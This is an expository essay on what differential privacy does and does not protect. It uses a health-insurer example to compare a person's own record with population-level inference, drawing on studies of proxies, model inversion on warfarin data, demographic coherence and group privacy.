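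The method can also justify a fairly large ε. It allows ε = 2.3 for a study that answers 10,000 questions about people's film ratings, where E is only $0.25 and each of the 870,000 participants is paid about $2.20. Whether that ε is reasonable depends almost entirely on whether $0.25 is the right value for E.

A DP study can even owe its participants less in total than an ordinary one. In a simpler film-ratings study, Hsu and colleagues assume that ordinary publication would expose one participant in 500 and that each exposure would cost $2,500. The ordinary study would need only about 115 participants but would owe each of them $5 for that risk, or $575 in total. The DP version needs 20,000 participants but owes them only about $40 in total. This comparison leaves out recruitment and any payment for people's time, which would probably cost far more than $575 for a study of 20,000.

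The method's weak point is E, which Hsu and colleagues admit there is no fully rigorous way to estimate, because people fear different things and judge small risks poorly. They propose paying everyone according to the highest plausible E, since a lower payment might drive away the people with the most to lose and bias the results. Many people have no choice about being in a dataset, including customers whose insurer summarises their records before deleting them. For these cases, Hsu and colleagues suggest calculating what it would have cost to persuade people to join. If the amount is small, they consider the expected harm small enough to go ahead.

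### The increase that happens anyway

If Gertrude stays out, her expected harm is the $1,000 that the coffee finding adds to her premium. If her premium cannot fall below $1,000, she would receive about $10 for taking part at ε = 0.01 under the formula of Hsu and colleagues. This is less than the $20 ceiling because the formula applies to the expected increase, not to the whole premium. She would receive nothing for the $1,000 itself, since she loses that whether she joins or not.

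Hsu and colleagues note in a footnote that a study might discover that smoking causes lung cancer and so raise insurance costs for all smokers. They assume that some authority has already decided to run the study, so their model doesn't address whether it should be run. Under the model, people are compensated only for the extra risk of being in the study. Hsu and colleagues add that deciding which harms a study should be held responsible for is not a purely technical question and might be one for the law.

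Nissim and colleagues call the $1,000 increase unavoidable for Gertrude, because she cannot stop other people from taking part. Reducing ε would lower the $20 ceiling but would not affect the $1,000 unless the researchers added so much noise that the link between coffee and strokes disappeared from the results. In the worst case at ε = 0.01, her premium rises by $1,020, and differential privacy limits only $20 of that increase.

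## Conclusions about a person that do not need her record

Gertrude's insurer added $1,000 to her premium because it knew she drank coffee and it had read that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Its conclusion about her risk was a population-level inference, meaning one drawn from a general pattern plus facts already known about the person. The insurer needed other people's records to draw it, but not hers. An older definition of disclosure would have counted this inference as a privacy failure, and DP grew out of a proof that no useful release can avoid such failures altogether.

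### Dalenius's goal

The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius wrote in 1977 that a disclosure takes place if a release of statistics makes it possible to determine a value more accurately than without the release (quoted in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, 2022). Any gain in accuracy counts, no matter whose records it came from. By this definition, the census figure for race in Montana mentioned earlier would be a disclosure about people who live there.

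Dwork's 2006 paper restated the definition as the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. People often attribute this goal to Dalenius, but he called the elimination of disclosure "not operationally feasible", as Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) note in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*.

### Why no useful release can meet it

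Dwork illustrates the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her exact height is a secret, and an observer knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells the observer very little until someone publishes average heights by nationality. If the Lithuanian average is 66 inches, the observer can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. This is possible even if she isn't in the database, and noise that hides any one woman's height would hardly change the average of a large survey.

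The general proof replaces the remark about Lithuanian women with an artificial hint. Suppose a study will soon settle whether coffee raises the risk of stroke, and an observer considers both answers equally likely. Someone who already knows the result tells the observer that Alice smokes if and only if coffee raises the risk. The hint is useless on its own. If the observer thought there was a 20% chance that Alice smokes, the estimate stays at 20%, because both answers about coffee still seem equally likely. Once the researchers publish their result, the observer knows whether she smokes.

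Dwork and Naor (2010) show in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that the same trick works for any useful release. They represent what readers learn from the release as a string of bits w, and the secret as a shorter string y. From w they extract a string r, as long as y, that looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the release. The hint is y ⊕ r, which is y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. Without the release, the hint also looks random. A reader of the release can work out r and flip the same bits back to recover y.

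Adding noise to the release does not prevent this. The reader then learns a string that differs from w in some places, so Dwork and Naor use a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same r from any string close enough to w. The proof does not apply to a release that is empty or purely random, but nobody learns anything from such a release. The proof also assumes that readers could not have predicted most of w, because a key they could guess would not hide anything.

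Encryption can meet a very similar goal because the intended recipient of a message has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. But the intended reader of a public statistic may also be the attacker.

Dwork and Naor admit that the observer in their proof is "arguably contrived", and nobody is likely to give an insurer a hint like the one about Alice. The proof rules out a promise to prevent every disclosure, but it does not show how often disclosures happen in practice. According to Dwork and Naor, DP promises instead that a person's own data will not cause a bad disclosure. One can still occur, and they write that nothing she does or fails to do could prevent it, which is little comfort if her premium goes up.

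### A health insurer reads a smoking study

An insurer can draw conclusions about its customers by combining a study's results with ordinary facts about them. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. A health insurer that didn't know about the link reads the results, then raises its premiums for smokers and lowers them for non-smokers. It does this for all its customers, whether or not they took part in the study.

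DP limits only how much a customer's own data can change the insurer's conclusions. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that using her data changes the probability an observer assigns to any statement about the dataset by at most e^ε − 1, or about 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

The study as a whole can change a premium far more than her own data do. Suppose it follows 100,000 smokers and 100,000 non-smokers for a year, and 2,000 of the smokers and 1,000 of the non-smokers die. An insurer that knew only the total of 3,000 deaths would estimate everyone's chance of dying at 1.5% and charge each customer $1,500 for the $100,000 life policy. Once it had read the figures for each group, it would charge smokers $2,000 and non-smokers $1,000.

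Now suppose the researchers add Laplace noise at ε = 1 before publishing the two death counts. For simplicity, assume the group sizes are public, so the noise has to hide only whether each person died. The noise changes each count by about one death on average. One death among 100,000 people changes the estimated death rate by one in 100,000 and the premium by $1. A smoker might pay $2,001 or $1,999 instead of $2,000, still about $1,000 more than a non-smoker.

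Her own record makes even less difference. If she took part and survived the year, leaving her out would give 2,000 deaths among 99,999 smokers and raise her premium by two cents, because her survival had slightly lowered the death rate.

The noise is also small compared with chance variation. The number of deaths among 100,000 people who each have a 2% risk varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 44. Even a study with no privacy protection could therefore easily lead an insurer to misprice the smoker's policy by about $40. In slides for a talk on the limits of DP, Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues likewise describe the noise in data about many people as essentially at the level of sampling error.

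A stricter ε increases the pricing error, but a larger study reduces it again:

| ε | Average error in the premium, 100,000 people per group | Average error in the premium, 10 million people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1 cent |
| 0.1 | $10 | 10 cents |
| 0.01 | $100 | $1 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $10 |

In the smaller study, ε would have to fall to around 0.001 before the noise was as large as the $1,000 gap between smokers and non-smokers. At that level, the study would be of little use to doctors as well. An insurer with access to data on 10 million people in each group could still set the two prices to within about $10.

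### Why the definition allows this

The study above would show no effect of smoking only if each group had 1,500 deaths, which would mean changing the outcomes of 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers. DP hides one such change, but it allows the output to look completely different after a thousand of them. Otherwise, the study could not detect the effect of smoking. Dwork and Naor say that they aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups, and Fioretto and colleagues write that accurate information about a group must encode some information about the individuals in it.

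Tschantz and colleagues explain this as the difference between causation and association. DP limits the causal effect of a person's data on the output, but the output can still be strongly associated with facts about her. A smoker's risk of dying closely matches the study's findings even if she had no influence on them, because smoking affects her much as it affects the participants. Tschantz and colleagues connect this to a distinction by Frank McSherry, one of DP's inventors, between secrets "about you" and secrets "from you". DP protects a secret from her, such as a survey answer, but the insurer can still estimate a secret about her, such as her risk of lung disease, from other people's answers.

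This also explains why the belief limits given earlier, which are limits on association, needed an assumption about the observer or about how people's records are related. The causal guarantee needs no such assumption, but a customer worried about her premium would want the limit on association.

### Traits that stand in for other traits

An insurer that doesn't know whether a customer smokes can look for a proxy, a known trait that predicts smoking. The proxy can be something nobody would think of keeping secret.

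A 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues found that Facebook "Likes" correlate with sexual orientation, political affiliation and religious views. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that an analyst could learn these correlations with DP and then apply them to anyone whose Likes are public. They attribute the loss of privacy to the user's decision to make the Likes public, not to the DP analysis, but add that it might still feel like a privacy harm to someone who didn't know what her Likes would reveal. Whether it is a privacy harm is disputed. Users could hardly have known about the correlations before somebody did the analysis, so it is hard to argue that they chose to reveal their religion.

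The same thing could happen with smoking. Suppose 20% of an insurer's customers smoke, and a DP study of shopping habits finds that 60% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers buy mints every week. Smokers who buy mints weekly then make up 12% of all customers (0.2 × 0.6), and non-smokers who do make up 8% (0.8 × 0.1). If a customer's shopping data shows that she buys mints every week, the insurer should therefore conclude that she is 60% likely to smoke. With the death rates above, her estimated chance of dying is 1.6% and her premium is $1,600. A customer who doesn't buy mints every week is only 10% likely to smoke and pays $1,100.

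In the coin-flip survey described earlier, a "yes" raised the probability that a person smokes from 20% to 43%. Buying the mints raises it from 20% to 60%, although the customer has never answered a question about smoking. In this example, the insurer can learn more about her from other people's data and her shopping habit than from her own protected answer.

An insurer can make a stronger inference by combining several proxies. Learning that someone buys mints multiplies the odds that she smokes by 6, from 1:4 to 6:4. If the insurer finds that she also has another trait that is just as informative, and the two traits are unrelated among smokers and among non-smokers, the odds rise to 9:1, a probability of 90%. None of this uses the customer's record in the study, so reducing ε would hinder the insurer only by making the estimated patterns less accurate for everyone.

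The 40% of regular mint buyers who don't smoke also pay $1,600. For them the insurer's conclusion is false, and they pay $500 more than non-smokers who don't buy mints. DP doesn't prevent this either, because the mistake doesn't come from their own records.

### Cormode's experiment

Cormode tested how well this works on real data in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010), later published in a conference version as *Personal privacy vs population privacy* (2011). The experiment used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that combines several known traits in the same way as the mints example. For each possible value of the hidden trait, the classifier multiplies the share of people who have that value by the share of those people who have each known trait. It then predicts the value with the highest result.

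The classifier needs only counts, such as how many sales workers are women or have a degree, and Cormode added DP noise to all of them. Each person appears in one count for every known trait. With five known traits, adding or removing a person changes five counts by 1 each, so the noise has a scale of 5/ε. That is 5 people at ε = 1 and 50 at ε = 0.1. Cormode then set any negative counts to zero and added 1 to every count so that no share would be zero. Post-processing preserves DP, so the finished classifier and all its predictions satisfy it too.

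Cormode used two public datasets. The Adult data came from a census-like survey of 30,718 people and included traits such as education, sex, working hours and whether their income exceeded $50,000. The Internet data came from a 1997 survey of 10,108 internet users. For each dataset, Cormode used the classifier to predict a hidden trait from a person's other traits, and repeated the test nine times with new noise each time.

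| Hidden trait | Possible values | Accuracy of always guessing the most common value | People for whom the classifier was more than 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation (Adult) | 14 | 13% | about 1% |
| Marital status (Adult) | 7 | 45% | about 25% |
| Occupation (Internet) | 5 | 23% | about 17% |
| Household income (Internet) | 9 | 18% | about 3% |

Accuracy fell only gradually as ε decreased. Earlier work on DP had mostly used values between 0.1 and 1, but Cormode tested values down to 0.01 and still found what the paper calls non-trivial accuracy on the Adult data. Predictions were considerably better for the people in the last column, where the classifier was more than 80% confident. In some cases, 85% of those predictions were correct.

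Cormode also trained the classifier on part of the Adult data and tested it on the people left out. It was about as accurate for them as for the people in the training data, whom they resembled.

The noise has so little effect because the groups are large. An average occupation in the Adult data has about 2,200 members, so an error of 50 barely changes the larger shares that the classifier uses. An error of 500, the scale of the noise at ε = 0.01, distorts them much more, though a common trait such as being male can still be detected.

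The classifier made confident predictions for only a minority of people, and someone using it could not tell which of those predictions were wrong. The data are also old and contain only a handful of traits. But naive Bayes is one of the simplest classifiers, and companies now hold far more facts about each customer, so the experiment probably understates what an insurer could infer today. Cormode notes that a blackmailer might tolerate a few false accusations, while a police force would need much stronger evidence to obtain a warrant. An insurer's tolerance for error is closer to the blackmailer's, because it sets prices based on probabilities. Cormode adds that a wrong belief can harm a person as much as a right one, for example by leading an insurer to refuse her cover.

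### Alternatives to adding noise

Some older anonymization methods don't prevent these inferences either. For example, l-diversity publishes people's records in small groups and hides which member of a group has which sensitive value. In a group of seven people with seven different occupations, someone guessing at random has a one in seven chance of picking a given person's occupation. Daniel Kifer devised an attack that improves on this by learning the correlations between traits from the published groups. Cormode ran it on the Adult data with groups of seven and found that it identified less than 30% of occupations correctly, which was worse than the classifier built from DP counts. Some researchers had taken Kifer's attack as a reason to abandon methods like l-diversity. Cormode replies that by the same logic they should also abandon DP.

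A publisher also cannot simply remove the correlations, because they are often the reason for collecting the data. Cormode gives the example of a finding that two glasses of wine a day reduce the chance of heart disease. A reader might use it to change her habits, while a healthcare provider might use it to decide which patients to treat first. Both rely on the same published finding, so adding noise cannot make it useless to the provider while keeping it useful to the reader.

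A publisher could withhold the results altogether, which Cormode considers appropriate for some data. Withholding them would make a difference where the pattern is expensive to discover. An insurer would probably not spend millions of dollars on a genetic study of many thousands of people, but it can build a classifier almost for free once someone has published the statistics. Withholding a study of smoking would achieve much less, because a large life insurer that asks its customers whether they smoke can count the deaths itself.

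## How much of an inference comes from the person's own record

The mint buyer in the earlier example paid $400 more because of a pattern in other people's data. Suppose she had also taken part in the shopping study, and the resulting model put her chance of smoking at 62% instead of 60% because it had partly memorized her record. Her premium would rise by another $20. Only that $20 is a participation harm, the part of a harm that would not have happened if she had stayed out of the study. Researchers have measured the size of both parts in real models.

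### Comparing people inside and outside the training data

Measuring the split for one person would mean training the model many times with her record and many times without it. Researchers usually compare groups instead. They divide a dataset at random, train a model on one part, and then try to guess a hidden trait for people in both parts, using the same kinds of known facts about each. People in the training data are members and the others are non-members. Because the division is random, the two groups are alike except that only the members' records went into the model. The accuracy of the guesses then splits as follows:

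accuracy for members − base rate = (accuracy for non-members − base rate) + (accuracy for members − accuracy for non-members)

The base rate is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The first bracket measures what the population pattern contributes, and the second measures what people's own records contribute.

Differential privacy (DP) limits only the part of an inference that comes from the person's own record. A guess computed from a DP model is post-processing, so the model's guarantee covers it too. Adding the person's record can multiply the chance of a right guess by at most e^ε and divide the chance of a wrong guess by at most the same factor. If the guess would be right half the time without the record, it can be right at most 55% of the time with it at ε = 0.1, and 82% at ε = 1.

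Comparing an attack's accuracy on people in a dataset with its accuracy on people outside it (non-members) prevents some false alarms. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) imagine a published dataset of professions in which 98% of construction workers are men. An attacker who guesses "male" for every construction worker in the data will be right 98% of the time. The same guess works equally well for construction workers outside the dataset, so beating a coin flip here is not evidence of a serious breach. As far as Francis and Wagner know, Samuel Yeom and colleagues (2018) were the first to use non-members as the baseline for this kind of attack.

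### The warfarin study

An older study, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), includes the numbers for this comparison but emphasizes a different one. It examined warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Medical researchers had published formulas that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medications and two genes. Fredrikson and colleagues asked whether someone could run such a formula backwards to infer a patient's genes.

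The researchers used data that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. They fitted a linear regression model to 2,644 patients and held back another 853 for validation. Their attack, called model inversion, assumes that the attacker knows the patient's stable dose and some background facts. The attacker enters those facts into the model with each possible version of the gene and gets a predicted dose for each. The attacker gives more weight to versions that are more common and to those where the model's usual error could more easily explain the gap between the predicted and actual doses, then picks the version with the most weight.

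One of the genes, VKORC1, comes in three combinations, and always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients. Model inversion was right for up to 58%, 22 percentage points better than guessing and only about 5 points worse than a model trained specifically to predict the gene. The attack failed on the other gene, CYP2C9, where even a model trained to predict the gene was no more accurate than the base rate of about 75%.

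The attack also worked slightly better on the training patients than on the validation patients. The paper's introduction reports a 4% difference in accuracy. The detailed results for VKORC1 show a difference of 3 points in accuracy and 4 points in the area under the ROC curve, which better reflects how well an attack predicts both common and rare values. The difference persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the data in 100 other ways, so it was probably not chance. Still, about 19 of the 22 points came from the general relationship between gene and dose.

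Francis and Wagner conclude from the small difference that Fredrikson and colleagues misjudged the model's privacy risk. They are right about the risk patients took by joining the dataset. But once the model is public, an insurer that knows a patient's dose can gain most of the 22 points even if the patient never joined it.

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested two DP methods available at the time. One adds noise to the regression calculation, and the other publishes a noisy histogram of the patients' data, to which anyone can fit a model. They built 100 private versions with each method at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100.

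With private regression at ε of 1 or below, the attack's accuracy in predicting VKORC1 showed no difference between training and validation patients. At ε = 1, it was only about 5 points above the base rate for both groups. The difference returned at ε = 5, and by ε = 20 the attack did nearly as well as on the ordinary model.

At ε = 1, the noise therefore removed much more than the 3 or 4 points that came from patients' own records. It also removed most of the population pattern, probably because the study had only 2,644 patients. Cormode's classifier worked at much smaller values of ε, but its dataset was more than ten times as large.

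The private histograms did worse, letting the attacker predict VKORC1 better for training patients than for validation patients at every ε tested, including 0.25. The difference was 3.9 to 5.9 points in area under the ROC curve, compared with 3.7 for regression without privacy protection. This is compatible with the guarantee, since ε = 0.25 still allows the accuracy of a guess to rise from 50% to 61%.

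The noise could also harm patients. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a clinical trial in which each patient's first dose was either the standard fixed amount or one chosen by the ordinary model or a private model. They then simulated each patient's response over 90 days, with doctors adjusting the dose, and calculated the risk of stroke, bleeding and death. At ε of 5 and below, the private models raised mortality to as much as 1.26 times the level under current practice. They improved on current practice only at ε of 20 or more, where they did little to keep patients' genes private. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they depend on a small dataset and on methods older than DP-SGD.

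### Attribute inference and imputation

Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by predicting a person's missing answer from her other answers, a method called imputation. Attribute inference has the same goal, but the attacker also has a model trained on the person's record. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether access to the model helps the attacker. This adds a third quantity to the comparison, namely what an observer could have guessed without the model.

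Jayaraman and Evans used 925,128 hospital records from Texas and about 1.7 million US census records. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each dataset. The Texas network predicted which surgical procedure a patient had. An observer then had to choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random choices would be right about 28% of the time. The observer also had complete records for 5,000, 500 or 50 other patients and could use them to learn how ethnicity relates to other traits.

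| Records the observer already has | Correct without the model | Correct when the observer can query the model | Correct when the observer can inspect its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The attacks in the last two columns combine information from the model with imputation. Earlier attacks relied on queries alone, and Jayaraman and Evans found that these revealed nothing that imputation could not. The earlier attacks were often less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

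Their paper introduces the attack on the model's internals. The observer uses the records it already has to find the ten neurons (the network's computing units) whose activity best tracks ethnicity, then ranks the patients by that activity. This hardly helps an observer with 5,000 records, but it doubles the success rate of one with 50.

Jayaraman and Evans then trained the networks with DP at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. For an observer with 5,000 records, the neuron attack by itself was now right for 49% of its choices among the training patients and 48% among other patients, so the training patients' own records contributed about one point. But for an observer with 50 records, the attack was still right 46% of the time, 22 points better than imputation. The one-point difference is for a single version of the attack. Across the three versions and both datasets, the attack's accuracy for people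 in the training data ranged from 7 points higher than for other people to 2 points lower.

DP training reduced the Texas network's accuracy in predicting surgical procedures for new patients from 46% to 30%, but the inference about ethnicity worked about as well as before. The census network, which predicted whether people earned more than $90,000, kept its 86% accuracy. The neuron attack on that network, which picked out Asian people, was right 88% of the time with DP and 85% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

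Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether people could protect themselves by withdrawing their records. In the ordinary Texas network, the neuron attack identified with high confidence about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation would have classed as non-Hispanic. After they deleted these patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 others had become exposed. They conclude that withholding a person's record may prevent inferences that come from that record, but not inferences that come from the population pattern. Only limits on who can use the model, or on what it reveals, would help against inferences from the population pattern.

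The table also suggests which insurers have the most to gain from someone else's model. A large insurer that already records a trait for its customers is like the observer with 5,000 records and would learn little. A new insurer, or an established one interested in a trait it has never recorded, is more like the observer with 50 records.

### What to compare an attack with

How much of an inference seems to come from a model depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes ideal imputation, where the observer's data match the training population exactly, from practical imputation, where they may not. If the observer's data misrepresent how traits are related within particular groups, practical imputation is likely to do worse than attacks on the model in the most vulnerable groups. An attack can therefore seem harmless when compared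 with ideal imputation but still be useful to a real insurer.

Recent papers try to isolate memorization more directly. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares a model trained on private data with one that has the same design and settings but different training records. If the first model consistently makes better inferences, it has probably memorized some of its data. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) tests synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and compares its attack with a baseline learned from a separate dataset that the attacker never uses.

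Averages can also hide a few people who are badly exposed. In 2019 John Abowd of the US Census Bureau reported that an attack on published tables from the 2010 census could correctly reconstruct records for 46% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper replied in 2021 that randomly assigning traits according to national statistics worked about as well. In 2022 Francis showed that giving everyone the majority value for their census block predicted race and ethnicity even better than the attack. But a revised analysis by Abowd and colleagues in 2023 set aside the people who belonged to their block's majority and found that the attack still predicted race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or close to a million people.

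Francis and Wagner therefore measure both how often an attacker's guesses are right and how many people the attacker can make them about. They combine these into one score for the attack and one for the baseline, each between 0 and 1, and define the loss of anonymity as

(attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

If the attacker makes a guess about everyone, the score is the share of right guesses. A rise from 75% to 95% then counts as a larger loss (0.8) than a rise from 10% to 30% (0.22), because it removes most of the remaining doubt. Francis and Wagner suggest that a loss below 0.5 is safe, but this is their judgement, not a result. For the baseline, they remove the target from the original data and make the best prediction they can from everyone else's records. In their experiments on moderately anonymized data, this approach flagged more than a quarter of attacks as risky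 that the earlier approach had labelled safe.

All of these comparisons assume that a non-member's data are really absent. If two people share a bank account and the researcher removes only one of them, the other's record may still contain the information being inferred. The baseline then looks too accurate, so the contribution of the removed person's own record looks too small.

### Demographic coherence

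*Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) turns the comparison between members and non-members into a formal requirement for releasing data. Bun, Carmosino and colleagues start from the principle that taking part in a study should not by itself materially change how a person is treated. They rejected comparing predictions made before and after a release because a useful release ought to change predictions.

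The test splits a dataset at random into two halves, A and B, and applies the release method only to A. Anyone may then use the release to build a predictor h, which gives each person a score between −1 and 1. A score near 1 is a confident prediction that the person has a trait, and a score near −1 is a confident prediction that the person doesn't. The test applies h to both halves and compares the two distributions of scores. It doesn't check whether the predictions are true, because an employer or insurer may act on a false one.

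The distance between the distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to the scores in one half that would reproduce the distribution in the other. It ranges from 0 to 2. For example, if 10% of the people in A score 1 where their counterparts in B score −1, and all other scores match, the distance is 0.2.

Differences in opposite directions can cancel out across a whole population, so the test also looks within groups chosen in advance, such as women or people with a disability. A release method enforces (α, β)-demographic coherence if, for every dataset and every way of building h from the release,

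Pr[distance between h(A_C) and h(B_C) exceeds α for some group C] ≤ β

Here h(A_C) and h(B_C) are the distributions of scores for members of group C in each half. A group counts only if it has at least γ members in the dataset, because a small group's scores can differ between the halves by chance. Suppose a dataset contains only two men over 60, and the predictor scores one of them −1 and the other 1. If the split separates them, the distance for their group is 2, the highest possible value, even if the predictor was built without using the data.

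Bun and colleagues illustrate the test with an example in which a government publishes survey records, without names, to support disability research, and an employer trains a model on them to avoid hiring people with cognitive disabilities. The researchers simulated this with 27,254 records from the 2019 American Community Survey, 1,521 of which belonged to people with a cognitive disability. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on half the records to predict cognitive disability from facts such as age, sex, race, education and type of work. They repeated this over many random splits of the records.

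The average distance was only 0.0773 for the whole dataset, but 1.561 for people with a cognitive disability. If every score was either −1 or 1, the share of disabled people the model identified was about 78 percentage points higher in the training half than in the other half. Bun and colleagues suggest that the available facts were not enough to predict who has a cognitive disability in general. The model therefore memorized many of the disabled people in its training data and predicted no disability for most other people. This barely shows in the average for the whole dataset because people with a cognitive disability make up less than 6% of it.

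In this example, most of the inference about disabled people came from their own records, which is almost the reverse of the warfarin result. Those who stayed out of the data would therefore have avoided most of the risk. The government released the records without noise, and DP could have prevented much of the harm.

### The ε that coherence requires

Bun and colleagues prove that DP releases enforce some degree of coherence. If someone fixed the predictor before the random split, the two halves of any large group would have similar scores, just as two large random samples of people have similar average heights. In the real test, the predictor depends on half A through the release. DP limits that dependence, so a large gap between the halves that would be extremely unlikely with a fixed predictor is still unlikely.

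In its simplest form, the theorem says that an ε-DP release enforces (α, β)-coherence if ε ≤ kα / ln(1/β), where k is a constant. The full version covers a dataset of n people and a list of m groups. Its main condition is that each group must have at least

γ = 33.2 × [ε²n/4 + (ε/2) × √(n × ln(4m/β)) + ln(16m/β)] / α²

members. The theorem sets a few other minimums, but they matter only for much smaller groups than those in the example below.

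Bun and colleagues apply this to the American Community Survey, which covers about 5 million people a year. They assume 100 groups that each make up at least 5% of the data, or 250,000 people. They set α at 0.2, which would rule out a predictor that reverses its prediction for more than 10% of a group because its members took part. They set β at e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. With these values, ε = 0.01 is small enough. Even at α = 1.4, which permits almost as large a gap as the disability experiment found, their table gives ε = 0.1.

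More data would not help much, because the first term in the formula grows in proportion to n, and so does the size of a group that makes up 5% of the data. For such groups, ε cannot exceed about 0.08 × α, or 0.16 at most, however large the dataset is. Bun and colleagues admit that the theorem probably requires an ε "too small for many practical applications", and it provides no assurance for a model trained at ε = 8.

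Such a model may still pass the test, because the theorem gives a value of ε that is sufficient but not necessary. Bun and colleagues expect that analysing particular DP methods directly could give better results. Jayaraman and Evans found only small differences between members and non-members at ε = 1, which also suggests that such a model could pass. But they tested a few specific attacks, while the theorem covers every possible predictor.

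Coherence is also a weaker requirement than DP. Bun and colleagues show that publishing the exact number of people who answered yes to one question satisfies coherence for large enough groups, although DP doesn't allow an exact count at any finite ε. A method that published a handful of people's full records could also satisfy coherence, because so few people would barely affect the distribution for a large group. Bun and colleagues therefore present coherence as one necessary condition for privacy, to be used together with others.

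An insurer can charge a whole group more using a model that passes the test. Bun and colleagues say that a predictor that assigns a trait to everyone does not count as incoherent, because its predictions are the same in both halves. Suppose an insurer's model identifies 90% of people with a cognitive disability in either half, and the insurer charges everyone identified double. Disabled people in the two halves would face the same distribution of premiums, so the distance for their group would be close to zero. It would stay close to zero if the insurer charged them ten times as much or refused to cover them. The higher premium for smokers in the earlier example would pass for the same reason.

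## Relatives, households and larger groups

A woman who stays out of a dataset may still have a husband, a sister or a son in it. People who live together often share a diet and an income, and blood relatives share genes, so an observer can learn about her from their records. Differential privacy limits what several related records can reveal together, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of records grows.

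### Group privacy

The definition of DP covers a change to one record. To cover k records, imagine changing them one at a time. Let D₀ be the original dataset, D₁ the dataset after one change, D₂ after two, and so on up to Dₖ. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so each step contributes a factor of at most e^ε:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S]

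A guarantee of ε for one person becomes a guarantee of kε for a group of k people. This property, called group privacy, follows from the definition and requires no extra noise. If δ is positive, it grows more than in proportion to k, because the calculation changes one record at a time and each step multiplies the δ from later steps by e^ε. For four records at ε = 0.5, the total is δ × (1 + e^0.5 + e^1 + e^1.5), or nearly 10δ.

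Take the $100,000 life policy and an insurer that puts a woman's chance of dying within the year at 2%. She lives in a household of four, all of whom took part in a study that published its results at ε = 0.5. Suppose their records are fully dependent, so that whatever is true of one is true of all, perhaps because they drink from the same contaminated well. The insurer then has only two possibilities to compare: either all four records show the danger or none does. Those two datasets are four changes apart. The odds formula used for Gertrude gives these ceilings:

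| Fully dependent records | Total ε | Highest estimate of her chance of dying | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.26% | $3,260 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.26% | $5,260 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.1% | $13,100 |
| 10 | 5 | 75.2% | $75,200 |
| 20 | 10 | 99.8% | $99,800 |

Her record alone could add at most $1,260 to her $2,000 premium, while the household's four records together could add up to $11,100. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a record, changing four records counts as eight steps, and the ceiling for the household rises to about 53%.

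Few households are this uniform, and the insurer would get close to the ceiling only if it knew a lot about the other participants. With that knowledge, an ordinary noisy count would be enough. At ε = 0.5 the count has an average error of 2, and this household changes the true count by 4.

A data holder can restore the original protection by making the household the privacy unit. Each person's share of the budget is then ε = 0.125, and the average error in the count rises from 2 to 8, which hardly matters in a study with thousands of deaths. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) calls this approach effective for correlated groups but warns that the noise becomes unmanageable as the groups grow. The data holder also has to know who belongs to each group, and an address doesn't identify a brother who lives in another city.

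### Groups of a thousand

For a thousand people at ε = 0.5, the permitted factor is e^500, a number with 218 digits. The formal guarantee then allows a belief to rise from 2% to practically 100%, so it places no useful limit on what someone could learn about the group.

To give a thousand people together the protection that one person has at ε = 0.5, a data holder would need to set ε = 0.0005 for each record. The noise added to a count would then average 2,000 in size. In the smoking study described earlier, 2,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers died, so the average noise would be at least as large as either count.

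More data would reduce the relative error if the group stayed at a thousand people. But an insurer sets prices for smokers in general, and a bigger study includes more of them, so protecting them all as one group would require noise that grows as fast as their number. Any method would face the same problem, because its output would have to look nearly the same whether all of the smokers had died or none had, and so nobody could learn from the study that smoking is dangerous.

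Some researchers would drop the group guarantee. Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Differential Privacy*, argue that it goes beyond DP's original aim of protecting individuals, and that statisticians usually regard accurate conclusions about groups as legitimate. Their alternative compares only the actual dataset with its neighbours, instead of comparing every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, so the data holder can fit the noise to the data it has.

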